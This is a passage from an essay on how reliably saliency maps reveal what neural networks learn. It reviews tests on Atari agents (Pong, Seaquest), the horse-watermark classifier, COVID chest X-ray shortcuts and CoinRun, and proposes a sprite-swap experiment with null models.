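Only three claims in the survey came with further evidence, which supported each of them. Two are from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), whose passages Atrey and colleagues reprint. Annasamy and Sycara inferred from object maps that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man might be memorising Pac-Man's positions. To test this, they added an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its earlier moves.

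This was a good test, because an agent that looked for pellets would probably have eaten one so close to its route. Comparing the result with how often the agent ate ordinary pellets in similar positions would make the test stronger, because the agent could have skipped this one while heading for something worth more.

Annasamy and Sycara's other claim was that their Space Invaders agent was repeating a habit instead of adjusting to where the ships were. The agent had a strong bias towards shooting from the left-hand end, which helped it to clear a triangular formation of ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships, which supports the claim. But anyone could have noticed the bias by watching the agent play, so the result doesn't show that the saliency map added much.

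The remaining claim, by Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, is that a Seaquest agent had not learned the importance of surfacing for air. When they let it play, it died mainly of suffocation rather than collisions with enemies. This gives the claim some support, since the result could easily have contradicted it. But they only watched the agent play, without changing anything in the game. An agent that encoded low oxygen but gave shooting a higher priority might have died the same way.

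All three claims were that the agent had memorised, repeated or failed to learn something, so a test succeeded when the agent did badly. The survey contains no comparable test of a claim that an agent had learned something sophisticated, such as aiming or planning. Researchers who suspect a weakness may be more inclined to look for it, and they may not publish tests that fail. So the three successes are no evidence that most of the 43 untested claims would pass.

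### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is the best case for comparing early claims with later tests. Greydanus and colleagues' agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. Its saliency map was dark over the ball and the opponent. They attributed this to both moving deterministically, so that the agent hardly needs to check them from frame to frame. They concluded that the agent was playing a learned series of moves and had overfitted to its opponent, but they did not test this by changing the opponent.

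*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) used a custom version of Pong with two kinds of opponent. One tracked the ball all the time. The other tracked it only while it was coming towards the opponent, and otherwise moved up or down at random. The second kind was surprisingly hard for the agent to beat, and the agent could not score above 15 points after 10,000 rounds of training. The paper suggests that an agent facing a constant tracker uses the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to where the ball is, but an erratic opponent might be harder to beat for other reasons.

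Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came to the same idea by building agents whose decisions people can read. The agents list the objects on the screen, compute relations between them, such as distances, and then choose an action with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree for the position they examined used the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

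The reason is that the opponent's program keeps its paddle level with the ball, after a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent that copies the opponent's height will nearly always be in the right place. They add that the ball flickers on the screen, which might make the paddle a more reliable guide.

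Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary deep networks, which had learned from pixels and had no readable tree. Saliency maps of these agents marked the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agents play sensibly by tracking all three. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play, the agents fell to the level of random play. Readable agents trained without the opponent in their inputs could play both versions of the game, so the task was still possible without seeing the opponent.

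The ordinary game never hides the opponent, so part of the collapse could have been a reaction to the unfamiliar screen. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the test that partly avoids this problem. It overwrites the paddle's position in the game's memory to create a "lazy enemy" that stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it back. The screen looks normal, but while the ball is coming towards the agent, the opponent's paddle no longer shows the ball's height.

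A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when either side reaches 21. PPO agents trained on the ordinary game scored 16.0 on average against the ordinary opponent and −12.6 against the lazy one. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start scored 18.1, so that version of the game is not harder to learn. The few people who tried both versions did about equally badly, scoring −13.7 against the ordinary opponent and −12.2 against the lazy one.

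Blüml and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with agents trained by six different methods:

| Training method | Ordinary opponent | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The performance of five of the six agents collapsed in the altered game. This is strong evidence that most Pong agents trained in the usual way depend on what the opponent's paddle does. An agent that ignored that paddle should have played about equally well in both versions, because the ball is just as visible in the altered game.

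The evidence that the PPO agents use the opponent's paddle instead of the ball is less complete. Against the lazy opponent in *HackAtari*, they scored −12.6 and random play scored −20.1, so they could still do something useful. They may have used both the ball and the paddle, which would fit their saliency maps. The decision tree that mostly ignored the ball belonged to the readable agents, and a deep network may work differently. A more direct test would be to put the opponent's paddle and the ball at different heights and see which one the agent follows.

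The same reliance appears in agents that never see a picture. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes small networks that received six numbers (the heights of the two paddles and the ball's position and velocity). Training favoured networks with few connections, which are easier to read. Some of these still won with a perfect score of 21, but the paper reports that they had the same flaw that Delfosse and colleagues found. Because they received the ball's exact position, flickering can't fully explain the flaw. The correlation between the ball and the opponent seems to be enough to cause it.

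The IMPALA agent lost only three points on average, and the uncertainty ranges for its two scores overlap, so it evidently didn't depend much on the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way IMPALA gathers experience and updates its policy may help, but they don't test this. Other changes did hurt IMPALA, whose score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 altered games in their main comparison.

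### What became of the early Pong claims?

Greydanus and colleagues seem to have been broadly right that Pong agents can overfit to their opponent, since most later agents play very badly when the opponent's habits change. There is less support for their explanation that an agent plays a memorised series of moves and doesn't need to look at its opponent. If that were so, hiding the opponent should make little difference, but Delfosse and colleagues' deep agents played far worse when it was hidden.

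The later tests used different agents, however. The agent of Greydanus and colleagues had a memory layer and played a game they describe as deterministic. In the later tests, the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose. A memorised series of moves would soon go wrong in that version, so learning one would have helped the later agents much less. Nobody seems to have run the original agent with the opponent hidden or made lazy, so the claim about that agent remains untested.

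The agent's saliency map could have been dark over the ball for other reasons. The mapping method blurs only the current frame, and the agent's memory still holds information from earlier ones. Blurring the ball in one frame may not matter much if the memory records where the ball was going. Greydanus and colleagues found some evidence that memory was important. When they shrank the agent's memory values by 1 per cent, its policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. But they warn that the policy might be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

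Another possibility is that the network could get the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, since the two are almost perfectly correlated. Both would then be dark on the map, for the same reason as the two parts of the screen in the earlier submarine example. The network's own paddle has no substitute, so it alone would be bright. Greydanus and colleagues saw this pattern and took it as a sign that the agent needed neither the ball nor the opponent's paddle. Blurring both at once would test this alternative explanation.

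Delfosse and colleagues say that their results call into question how faithful saliency maps are. But the maps in their own case may have been accurate, since they marked the opponent's paddle as important, and it was. The mistake would have come from the observer, who sees three bright objects and assumes that the agent uses them as a person would, tracking the ball and trying to beat the opponent. An agent that uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball could produce the same map.

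## When has a saliency map led to a correct finding?

The strongest defence of drawing conclusions from saliency maps comes from three studies published between 2019 and 2021. In each, researchers used maps to help form a hypothesis, then tested it by changing the picture or the network, and the results supported it. Those tests provided most of the evidence, but the maps helped the researchers decide what to change.

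### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of system that summarises the local textures in a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the older system. Average precision is a score out of 100 for ranking pictures that contain an object above those that don't.

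The team used layer-wise relevance propagation to make maps for both systems. The network's map was bright on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the picture had a small copyright tag. The researchers looked through the collection and found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures were gathered automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a watermark. People had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

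The researchers now hypothesised that the tag made the Fisher vector classifier label pictures as horses. The map alone left room for doubt, partly because the method can draw only a coarse map for this kind of classifier. To test the hypothesis, they edited the tag out of a horse picture. The classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the classifier labelled the car a horse.

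The map gave enough reason to spend ten minutes editing an image, but the edit provided much stronger evidence, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the hypothesis has a starting probability of 5 per cent, and a bright corner on the map is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Seeing the bright corner then raises the probability to 17 per cent. Suppose also that pasting the tag onto the car image has a 90 per cent chance of changing the classification to "horse" if the hypothesis is true, and a 1 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing that change raises the probability from 17 to 95 per cent.

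The published tests use individual pictures, and Lapuschkin and colleagues don't report how many horse pictures the classifier would miss without their tags, or how many car pictures it would label as horses if a tag were added. The tag can't explain most of the classifier's success, since four-fifths of the horse pictures have none. When the team grouped the maps of horse pictures by similarity, some groups were bright on the horse and rider, some on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag (one for upright pictures and one for wide ones). So the common summary that this classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag is true only of some pictures.

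The test scores alone might have led a careful reader to suspect a problem. The Fisher vector classifier was 34 points behind the network on dogs and 13 points behind on cows, but only about one point behind on horses. That pattern suggests that something other than the animal was helping it classify horses, but only the map pointed to the tag.

Inspecting maps by eye can miss a fault, as it did with the way the network recognised aeroplanes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded other shapes by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network learned to use to recognise them. The researchers missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes, and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed considerably.

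The same paper makes a claim about Breakout that it doesn't test in this way. The team trained six networks on the game, saving each one 200 times during training. After about 50 saves, the tunnels (cleared columns at the sides of the wall) became brighter on the maps, and the researchers concluded that this "clearly indicates the unfolding of strategic behavior". Plain gradient maps of the same six networks did not respond to the tunnels. The agents started digging tunnels at about that stage of training, so the maps fit the behaviour, but nobody altered a tunnel to find out what the networks had learned about it.

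### Letters and shoulders on chest X-rays

In 2020 several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 very accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their first data set had 408 X-rays of infected patients, taken mainly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. A network could therefore separate the infected patients from the others using any systematic difference between the two sources, even one unrelated to disease.

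The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but their predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so excessive network complexity did not explain the drop. The Spanish set might have included infected patients whose lungs looked normal, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

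The next step used saliency maps. They were sometimes bright on the lungs, as they should be, but also on arrows drawn on the images, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. They were frequently bright on laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

To test the letters, the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected patient, which divides them by about 280. Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of these patches lowered the infected patient's odds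 more than the marker did, and that only four raised the uninfected patient's odds more.

They tested the shoulders in a similar way. In the X-rays of infected patients, the shoulders tended to be at the upper edge of the image, and the maps highlighted them. In other X-rays, the shoulders were slightly lower and the maps did not highlight them. The researchers guessed that the network was using shoulders in the top corners as a sign of disease. When they moved the shoulders in an uninfected patient's X-ray into the corners, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. Again, about four in 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

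The random patches make this a better test than the one on the horse pictures, although the figures come from very few X-rays. The control is imperfect because most random patches contain no lettering, and a network might react strongly to any sharp white letter. However, the odds rose with one marker and fell with the other, which a general reaction to letters would not explain.

The maps were only partly responsible for this finding. The team suspected shortcuts because of how the training data had been assembled, according to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they first saw performance drop on new data and then looked for the shortcuts. An earlier study by other researchers had also found a pneumonia detector that relied on text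 in X-rays. So the claim that the model used shortcuts had good support before anyone looked at a map, and the letters were an obvious one to check for. The position of the shoulders is a better example of something the maps helped to discover.

The performance drop could not have replaced the maps, because it doesn't show which shortcuts a network uses. It can also miss shortcuts that work at both sets of hospitals. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at both. If more men than women were infected at both, a network could use sex to gain accuracy without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is plausible but less certain than the marker result, because they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from such shortcuts.

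### The buzzsaw in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and pits to reach a coin at the end of the level. In *Understanding RL vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on it for about two billion timesteps. The game generates every level at random, so the agent can't rely on memorised routes.

Their maps start from a convolutional layer in the middle of the network, not from the pixels. The layer has 32 filters, and the units that share a filter make up a channel. The researchers used integrated gradients to measure how much each unit contributed to the value estimate, which in this game is roughly the agent's estimated chance of reaching the coin. They then condensed the channels into a few "features" with a standard technique and looked at the screens on which each feature was most active. One feature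 responded mainly to buzzsaws, and another to enemies moving left.

Up to this point the labels were readings of pictures, like those in the Atari papers. Hilton and colleagues tested them by editing the network. A feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of channel activations, and the edit multiplies the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. This removes whatever part of the activations points along v and keeps the rest. With only two channels, activations of 3 and 2 and v = (1, 0), the next layer would receive 0 and 2. The features here lay almost entirely in single channels, so the edit came close to switching off one channel. If the labels were right, the agent without the buzzsaw feature should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before.

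| Percentage of 10,000 levels failed because of: | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent die on buzzsaws about 34 times as often but did not increase its other failures. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the feature to avoid buzzsaws. If the feature had represented obstacles in general, deaths from enemies should have risen too. If it had tended to be active near buzzsaws without affecting the agent's moves, removing it should have changed very little.

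The second edit was less selective. Deaths from enemies moving right rose eightfold, although Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They note that enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise.

In the last row of the table, the buzzsaws were invisible and killed the original agent in 32 per cent of levels. Removing the buzzsaw feature therefore produced only about 39 per cent of the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws. Further edits raised this to about 50 per cent before they began to damage other abilities. The agent must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers' maps did not reveal.

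Other readings in the article had no such test. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single timestep, and the researchers inferred from the map that the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. That may well be right. They could have checked by painting over the shape, but they don't report doing so.

Maps from the ordinary game could not show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end in training. The maps showed the coin counting in favour of success, as one would expect of an agent pursuing the coin. But when other researchers trained agents on the ordinary game and then put the coin in random places, the agents usually ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The agent that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same. Hilton and colleagues had also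 warned that different sets of contributions can produce the same value estimate. If reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the long wall that also appears there, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

The random levels may also have made this agent unusually easy to interpret. The team trained more agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features they could interpret. The average rose from 20 per cent with 100 levels to 84 per cent with 100,000. The judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75 per cent. Hilton and colleagues call the idea that varied training produces interpretable features "highly unproven". If it is right, success with CoinRun is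 weak evidence that the same methods would work on agents trained on Atari games, which repeat the same few screens.

### Faults planted on purpose

These three cases can't show how often maps reveal a fault, because nobody knows how many faults readers have missed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a signal to the training pictures for one class, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to pictures from other classes made it assign more than 85 per cent of them to that class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10 per cent.

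They then compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the planted signal. Their similarity score is 1 for identical maps, and they treat scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for pictures that contained the tag.

| Mapping method | Hands: faulty | Hands: sound | Knees: faulty | Knees: sound | Dogs: faulty | Dogs: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
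| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag nearly as clearly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. For dogs, the gradient map of the network that ignored the tag resembled the ideal map more closely than did that of the network that relied on it. A reader who saw a bright tag would therefore have had little reason to conclude that the network was using it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different mapping method, but they could have had the same problem if they had stopped at the map.

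None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. A blur has no outline for a map to highlight, and readers may not think of blurriness as something a network could use. Medical images contain real faults of this sort. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that infected and uninfected patients' X-rays in COVIDx, a public collection, differed in sharpness and contrast. It found this without saliency maps, by training separate networks to each detect one specific difference.

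Adebayo and colleagues also considered a reader who sees only pictures without the planted signal. No map can highlight a signal that isn't in the picture, so the reader would have to notice something odd about the rest of the map. They compared maps from faulty and sound networks on such pictures and concluded that the maps would not alert the reader. Their results are less decisive, because similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the four methods, which is weak by their own standard, so the maps did differ. But maps from two sound networks might differ just as much, and the paper's main results don't include that comparison.

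This partly explains why the horse tag was easier to find. It was already in a fifth of the horse pictures, so anyone who looked at a few dozen maps would probably come across it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that in an extreme case like this one, an explanation can expose the fault from a single test picture. That is true if the picture contains the tag and the reader recognises it as irrelevant.

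A study tested whether 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, could spot the faults in networks that identify dog breeds. Some participants were warned about possible irrelevant signals. All rated how likely they were to recommend a network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With saliency maps, the median rating was 4 for the sound network and 3 for the faulty one, with or without the warning. When participants saw no explanation, the faulty network's median rating was 4.

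Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps were not effective, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. That seems slightly harsh, since the maps did lower people's opinion of the faulty network. Only one group clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2. That group had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a concept such as stripes affects the output. The user has to name the concept in advance, so TCAV could not have helped anyone who didn't know what to name.

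*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect faults the reader doesn't know about. It proposes a different way to score methods, which works for every type of explanation. How badly maps do may therefore depend partly on how they are scored, but the similar scores for faulty and sound networks are still a problem for anyone who judges maps by eye.

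### Why these claims were easier to establish

The successful claims were narrow. "The tag raises the score for 'horse'" is about one part of the picture and one output, and anyone with image-editing software can test it in a few minutes. The test could easily have failed, because the classifier might still have labeled the car a car after the tag was added. There is no obvious test of this kind for the claim that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance".

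The two claims about image classifiers were also easier to support because they described faults. To show this kind of fault, it is enough to know where a network gets its information. A copyright tag has nothing to do with horses, so relying on it is a mistake, whether the classifier treats the tag as text, as a texture or as a bright spot in a corner. Location isn't enough to support a claim of competence, because a map that is bright on the horse is compatible with recognising horses and with recognising brown hair. The buzzsaw claim was about a competence, and to establish it Hilton and colleagues had to find the feature inside the network and remove it.

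Researchers have recently called for more tests of that kind. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about how a network works should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new failures. They cite the success of Sieve, a 2024 project in which researchers strengthened a language model's features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text. The model then did better on programming problems that required regular expressions. They also describe a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had identified in chat-formatted text and which did not carry over to ordinary web text. Other researchers look for shortcuts before training begins. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names patient positioning and text annotations as shortcuts in medical imaging, and proposes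 screening the X-rays themselves.

The published successes are a selected sample, because a researcher who pastes a tag onto a car and finds that the classifier still labels it a car has nothing striking to publish. Even in the successful papers, it is hard to tell how many bright regions turned out not to matter. DeGrave and colleagues list at least five kinds of suspicious region outside the lungs, but their main text gives numerical tests for only the markers and the shoulders. These cases show that a saliency map can lead to a correct finding, but not how often a hypothesis taken from a map would pass a test.

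## How can a hypothesis suggested by a map be given a real test?

The hypothesis about the horse photographs was easy to test, because it already implied what should happen when somebody pasted the tag onto a car. Most claims about agents need rewording before anyone can test them. Atrey and colleagues offer a template for the three-part claims they recommend:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

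X is a set of things a person can identify in the picture, R is a function of the pixels, which the agent learned in training, and B is what the agent does over many frames. For the tunnel in Breakout, X is the bricks, R detects a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

Writing the step from X to R as an arrow, which looks like a logical implication, doesn't make it any more valid than it was for the oxygen bar. The template also has no place for rival representations, and an author could still fill in the middle part with a word such as "misunderstand".

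### Rewording the claim about the diver

In Seaquest, the player scores by shooting sharks and enemy submarines and by rescuing divers. Zahavy and colleagues printed maps of three frames showing a diver. From one, they claimed that the agent shot at a diver it had mistaken for an enemy. They wrote that the network noticed both a diver and an enemy in another, and that in the third it did not notice the diver. They concluded that the agent "sometimes treats it as an enemy". Since "sometimes" doesn't specify how often, it is hard to think of a map that would have counted against this conclusion.

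The scoring rules suggest other explanations. At the start of the game, shooting an enemy earns 20 points at once. A diver is worth 50, but only after the player has collected six and surfaced. Training also limited every reward to between −1 and 1, which shrank the bonus for the six divers. An agent could therefore tell divers from enemies and still have little reason to collect them.

The agent has one reason to keep track of divers, because it loses a life if it surfaces without one and refills its air if it surfaces with at least one. Zahavy and colleagues found that their agent had learned not to surface fully without a diver, and that the activity of its last hidden layer differed once it had collected one. So the network encodes something about collected divers. It could get that information from the few pixels that record a collected diver, without recognising divers in the water.

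A testable version of the claim might be:

{a diver} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {one response to divers and enemies} resulting in {firing at a diver about as often as at an enemy in the same position}

This is a more limited claim than the original, because it no longer implies that the agent has an idea of an enemy and misapplies it, but a test could show that it is false.

One rival hypothesis is that the agent fires at anything that appears at its own height. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) gives a similar explanation for another Seaquest agent, after finding one fish much brighter than two others on a map. That explanation also came from a map, made by guided backpropagation, the method that gave nearly the same maps for random networks as for trained ones. The explanation is therefore worth testing but not established.

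### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. The experimenter swaps the sprites (the small pictures the game draws for each object) so that divers look like enemies and enemies look like divers, but each keeps its own movements and effect on the score. The experimenter also tries an unfamiliar shape and an empty row.

| What the agent has learned | Ordinary sprites | Swapped sprites | Unfamiliar shape |
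|---|---|---|---|
| One response to divers and enemies (the claim) | Fires at both about equally | No change | Fires less |
| To fire at anything at its own height | Fires at both about equally | No change | Fires as much |
| To fire at enemies, which it recognises by shape | Fires mostly at enemies | Fires mostly at divers that look like enemies | Fires less |
| To fire at enemies, which it recognises by movement | Fires mostly at enemies | Still fires mostly at enemies | Depends on how the shape moves |
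| To fire out of habit, whatever is there | Fires at both about equally | No change | Fires as much, even at an empty row |

The swap could refute the claim but not establish it, because three of the five explanations predict no change. Telling those three apart requires the unfamiliar shape and the empty row.

The experimenter saves 400 positions from new games. In each, she puts one object in the submarine's row at a fixed distance, clears away everything else, and lets the agent play for 30 frames. She measures the share of positions from which the agent fires towards the object, using the same positions for every sprite. The network receives a short history of frames, so the new sprite has to appear in all of them, or the object will seem to change shape as it moves.

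*HackAtari*, by Delfosse and colleagues, would help with part of this because it provides versions of Seaquest with no enemies and with an oxygen bar that stays full. Its list of changes to the game doesn't include a sprite swap, so somebody would have to write one or edit the frames.

The experimenter also decides in advance what would refute the claim. Suppose she allows the firing rates for enemies and divers to differ by up to 10 percentage points. The claim fails if the 95 per cent interval for the difference lies entirely outside the range from −10 to 10, and passes this part of the test if the interval lies entirely inside it. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

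If the agent fires at 70 per cent of enemies and 45 per cent of divers, the interval for the difference runs from about 18 to 32 points, and the claim fails. At 70 and 67 per cent, it runs from −3 to 9, and the claim passes. With only 50 positions, the same rates would give an interval from −15 to 21, which is too wide to decide either way.

The submarine explodes if it hits a shark but not if it touches a diver. An agent that treats both as enemies should steer away from both as well as fire at both. If it fires at both but dodges only sharks, it treats them alike when shooting but not when steering.

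The published maps show what affects the agent's value estimate, not what affects its choice to fire. The experimenter should therefore also check whether adding a diver changes the value estimate in the same way as adding an enemy. Zahavy and colleagues report that the estimates were highly correlated with the number of enemies, and that an available diver did not raise them. If more enemies went with higher estimates, these findings already count somewhat against the claim.

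A diver that looks like a shark never appears in the ordinary game, so the agent might simply be reacting to the unfamiliar combination. Swapping the sprites of sharks and enemy submarines would show roughly how much an unfamiliar combination matters when both objects are enemies.

### Null models and new games

An agent with random weights plays too badly to be a useful comparison for firing, but its saliency map shows whether a diver would be bright without any training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this comparison needs few random networks. If the diver is brighter in the trained network's map than in the maps of all B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks can give a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

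For behaviour, a better null model is an agent trained on a version of Seaquest without divers, so that it can't have learned anything about them. If it fires at the first divers it encounters as often as the ordinary agent does, the ordinary agent's shots are no evidence that it learned anything about divers. The ordinary agent may just have learned to shoot enemies and extended this to other swimming objects.

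The design also needs a positive control, an agent that should learn to steer towards divers because it receives a reward for each one as soon as it touches it. If the test finds no difference between divers and enemies even for this agent, the test is too crude to detect one. Both comparisons require training new agents, preferably several of each, which takes far more computation than using random weights.

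The test must exclude the frame that suggested the hypothesis and any other frame the researcher has already looked through. That could be a lot of frames, since Zahavy and colleagues' tool covered 120,000 recorded states. The test needs new games with random starting points or occasional random actions, because in a deterministic game an agent that always picks its top-ranked action will replay the same moves. The experimenter can use a few of these games to settle details such as the 30-frame limit, but should then set them aside and run the final test once on the rest.

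If the claim survived all these tests, they would show that the agent shoots and steers the same way around divers and enemies, but differently around other shapes. Whether that counts as misunderstanding what a diver is depends on how "misunderstanding" is defined.

### What the wider proposals ask for

Leavitt and Morcos think interpretability research in general needs clearer hypotheses, and they show how to improve a hypothesis step by step. Their example is about neurons (single units in a network) that respond to a particular feature, such as curves.

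1. The very weak version is that such neurons "are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network). Nobody can say what would count as not being the foundation.
2. The weak version predicts that such neurons exist. This could be false, but finding some wouldn't show that the network needs them.
3. The average version predicts that removing them lowers the network's accuracy.
4. The strong version predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also names a rival, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, and predicts that removing a combination that represents curves would then do more damage.

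The phrase "misunderstood as an enemy" belongs on the first step, and a prediction that the diver will be bright belongs on the second. The table above is an attempt at the fourth.

Leavitt and Morcos say that their strong version separates necessity from sufficiency. This seems wrong, because both experiments in that version remove something from a trained network, and they argue earlier in the paper that removing single neurons can't show sufficiency. The distinction is easier to test with divers. Removing a diver from a frame shows whether the agent needs it there in order to fire, and adding one to an empty row shows whether a diver is enough to make the agent fire.

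They also advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and to replace visual inspection with numbers where possible. Their advice allows a saliency map to supply the idea and another method to test it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is less concerned with a single sharp hypothesis than with how many explanations survive the evidence. It asks researchers to declare which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The score of an explanation e is then its average error:

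L(e) = average over questions q of D(the system's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

In the diver experiment, each question could be how often the agent fires in a given situation, and D could be the difference in percentage points. These rates are invented:

| | Empty row | Unfamiliar shape | Diver | Enemy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 20% | 60% | 62% | 65% | – |
| One response to divers and enemies | 20% | 20% | 65% | 65% | 10.75 |
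| Fires at anything at its own height | 20% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 2 |

The second explanation clearly does better. But if the experimenter had left out the unfamiliar shape, both would have had an average error of 1, and she could not have chosen between them. When several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. It also recommends reporting uncertainty estimates, comparisons with null models, the scope of the claim, and the error of the best explanation, since a large error means that none of the candidates is adequate.

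According to the paper, a researcher can still choose the questions and candidates so that the test favours the explanation she prefers. The framework only requires her to report those choices, which helps readers who can think of a candidate she left out.

Lee and colleagues put more weight on whether a claim holds in new conditions. They imagine a translation system trained on text in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A unit that is active for "doctor" is then also active for "man", and no example like the training text can show which one it represents. An ordinary game of Seaquest has the same limitation because diver shapes always come with diver movements, but swapping the sprites separates the two.

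They also doubt that causal methods, which change something inside a network and observe the effect, are as decisive as they look. The same change often affects several behaviours at once, it may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features can seem to control the same behaviour. Their evidence comes mainly from language models and sparse autoencoders, so it is only indirect evidence about swapping sprites in a game, but similar problems could occur there. A swap might alter where the submarine goes as well as when it fires, and an average over 400 positions could hide the fact that the effect is large in 200 of them and absent in the other 200. The experimenter should therefore report how the effect varies between positions.

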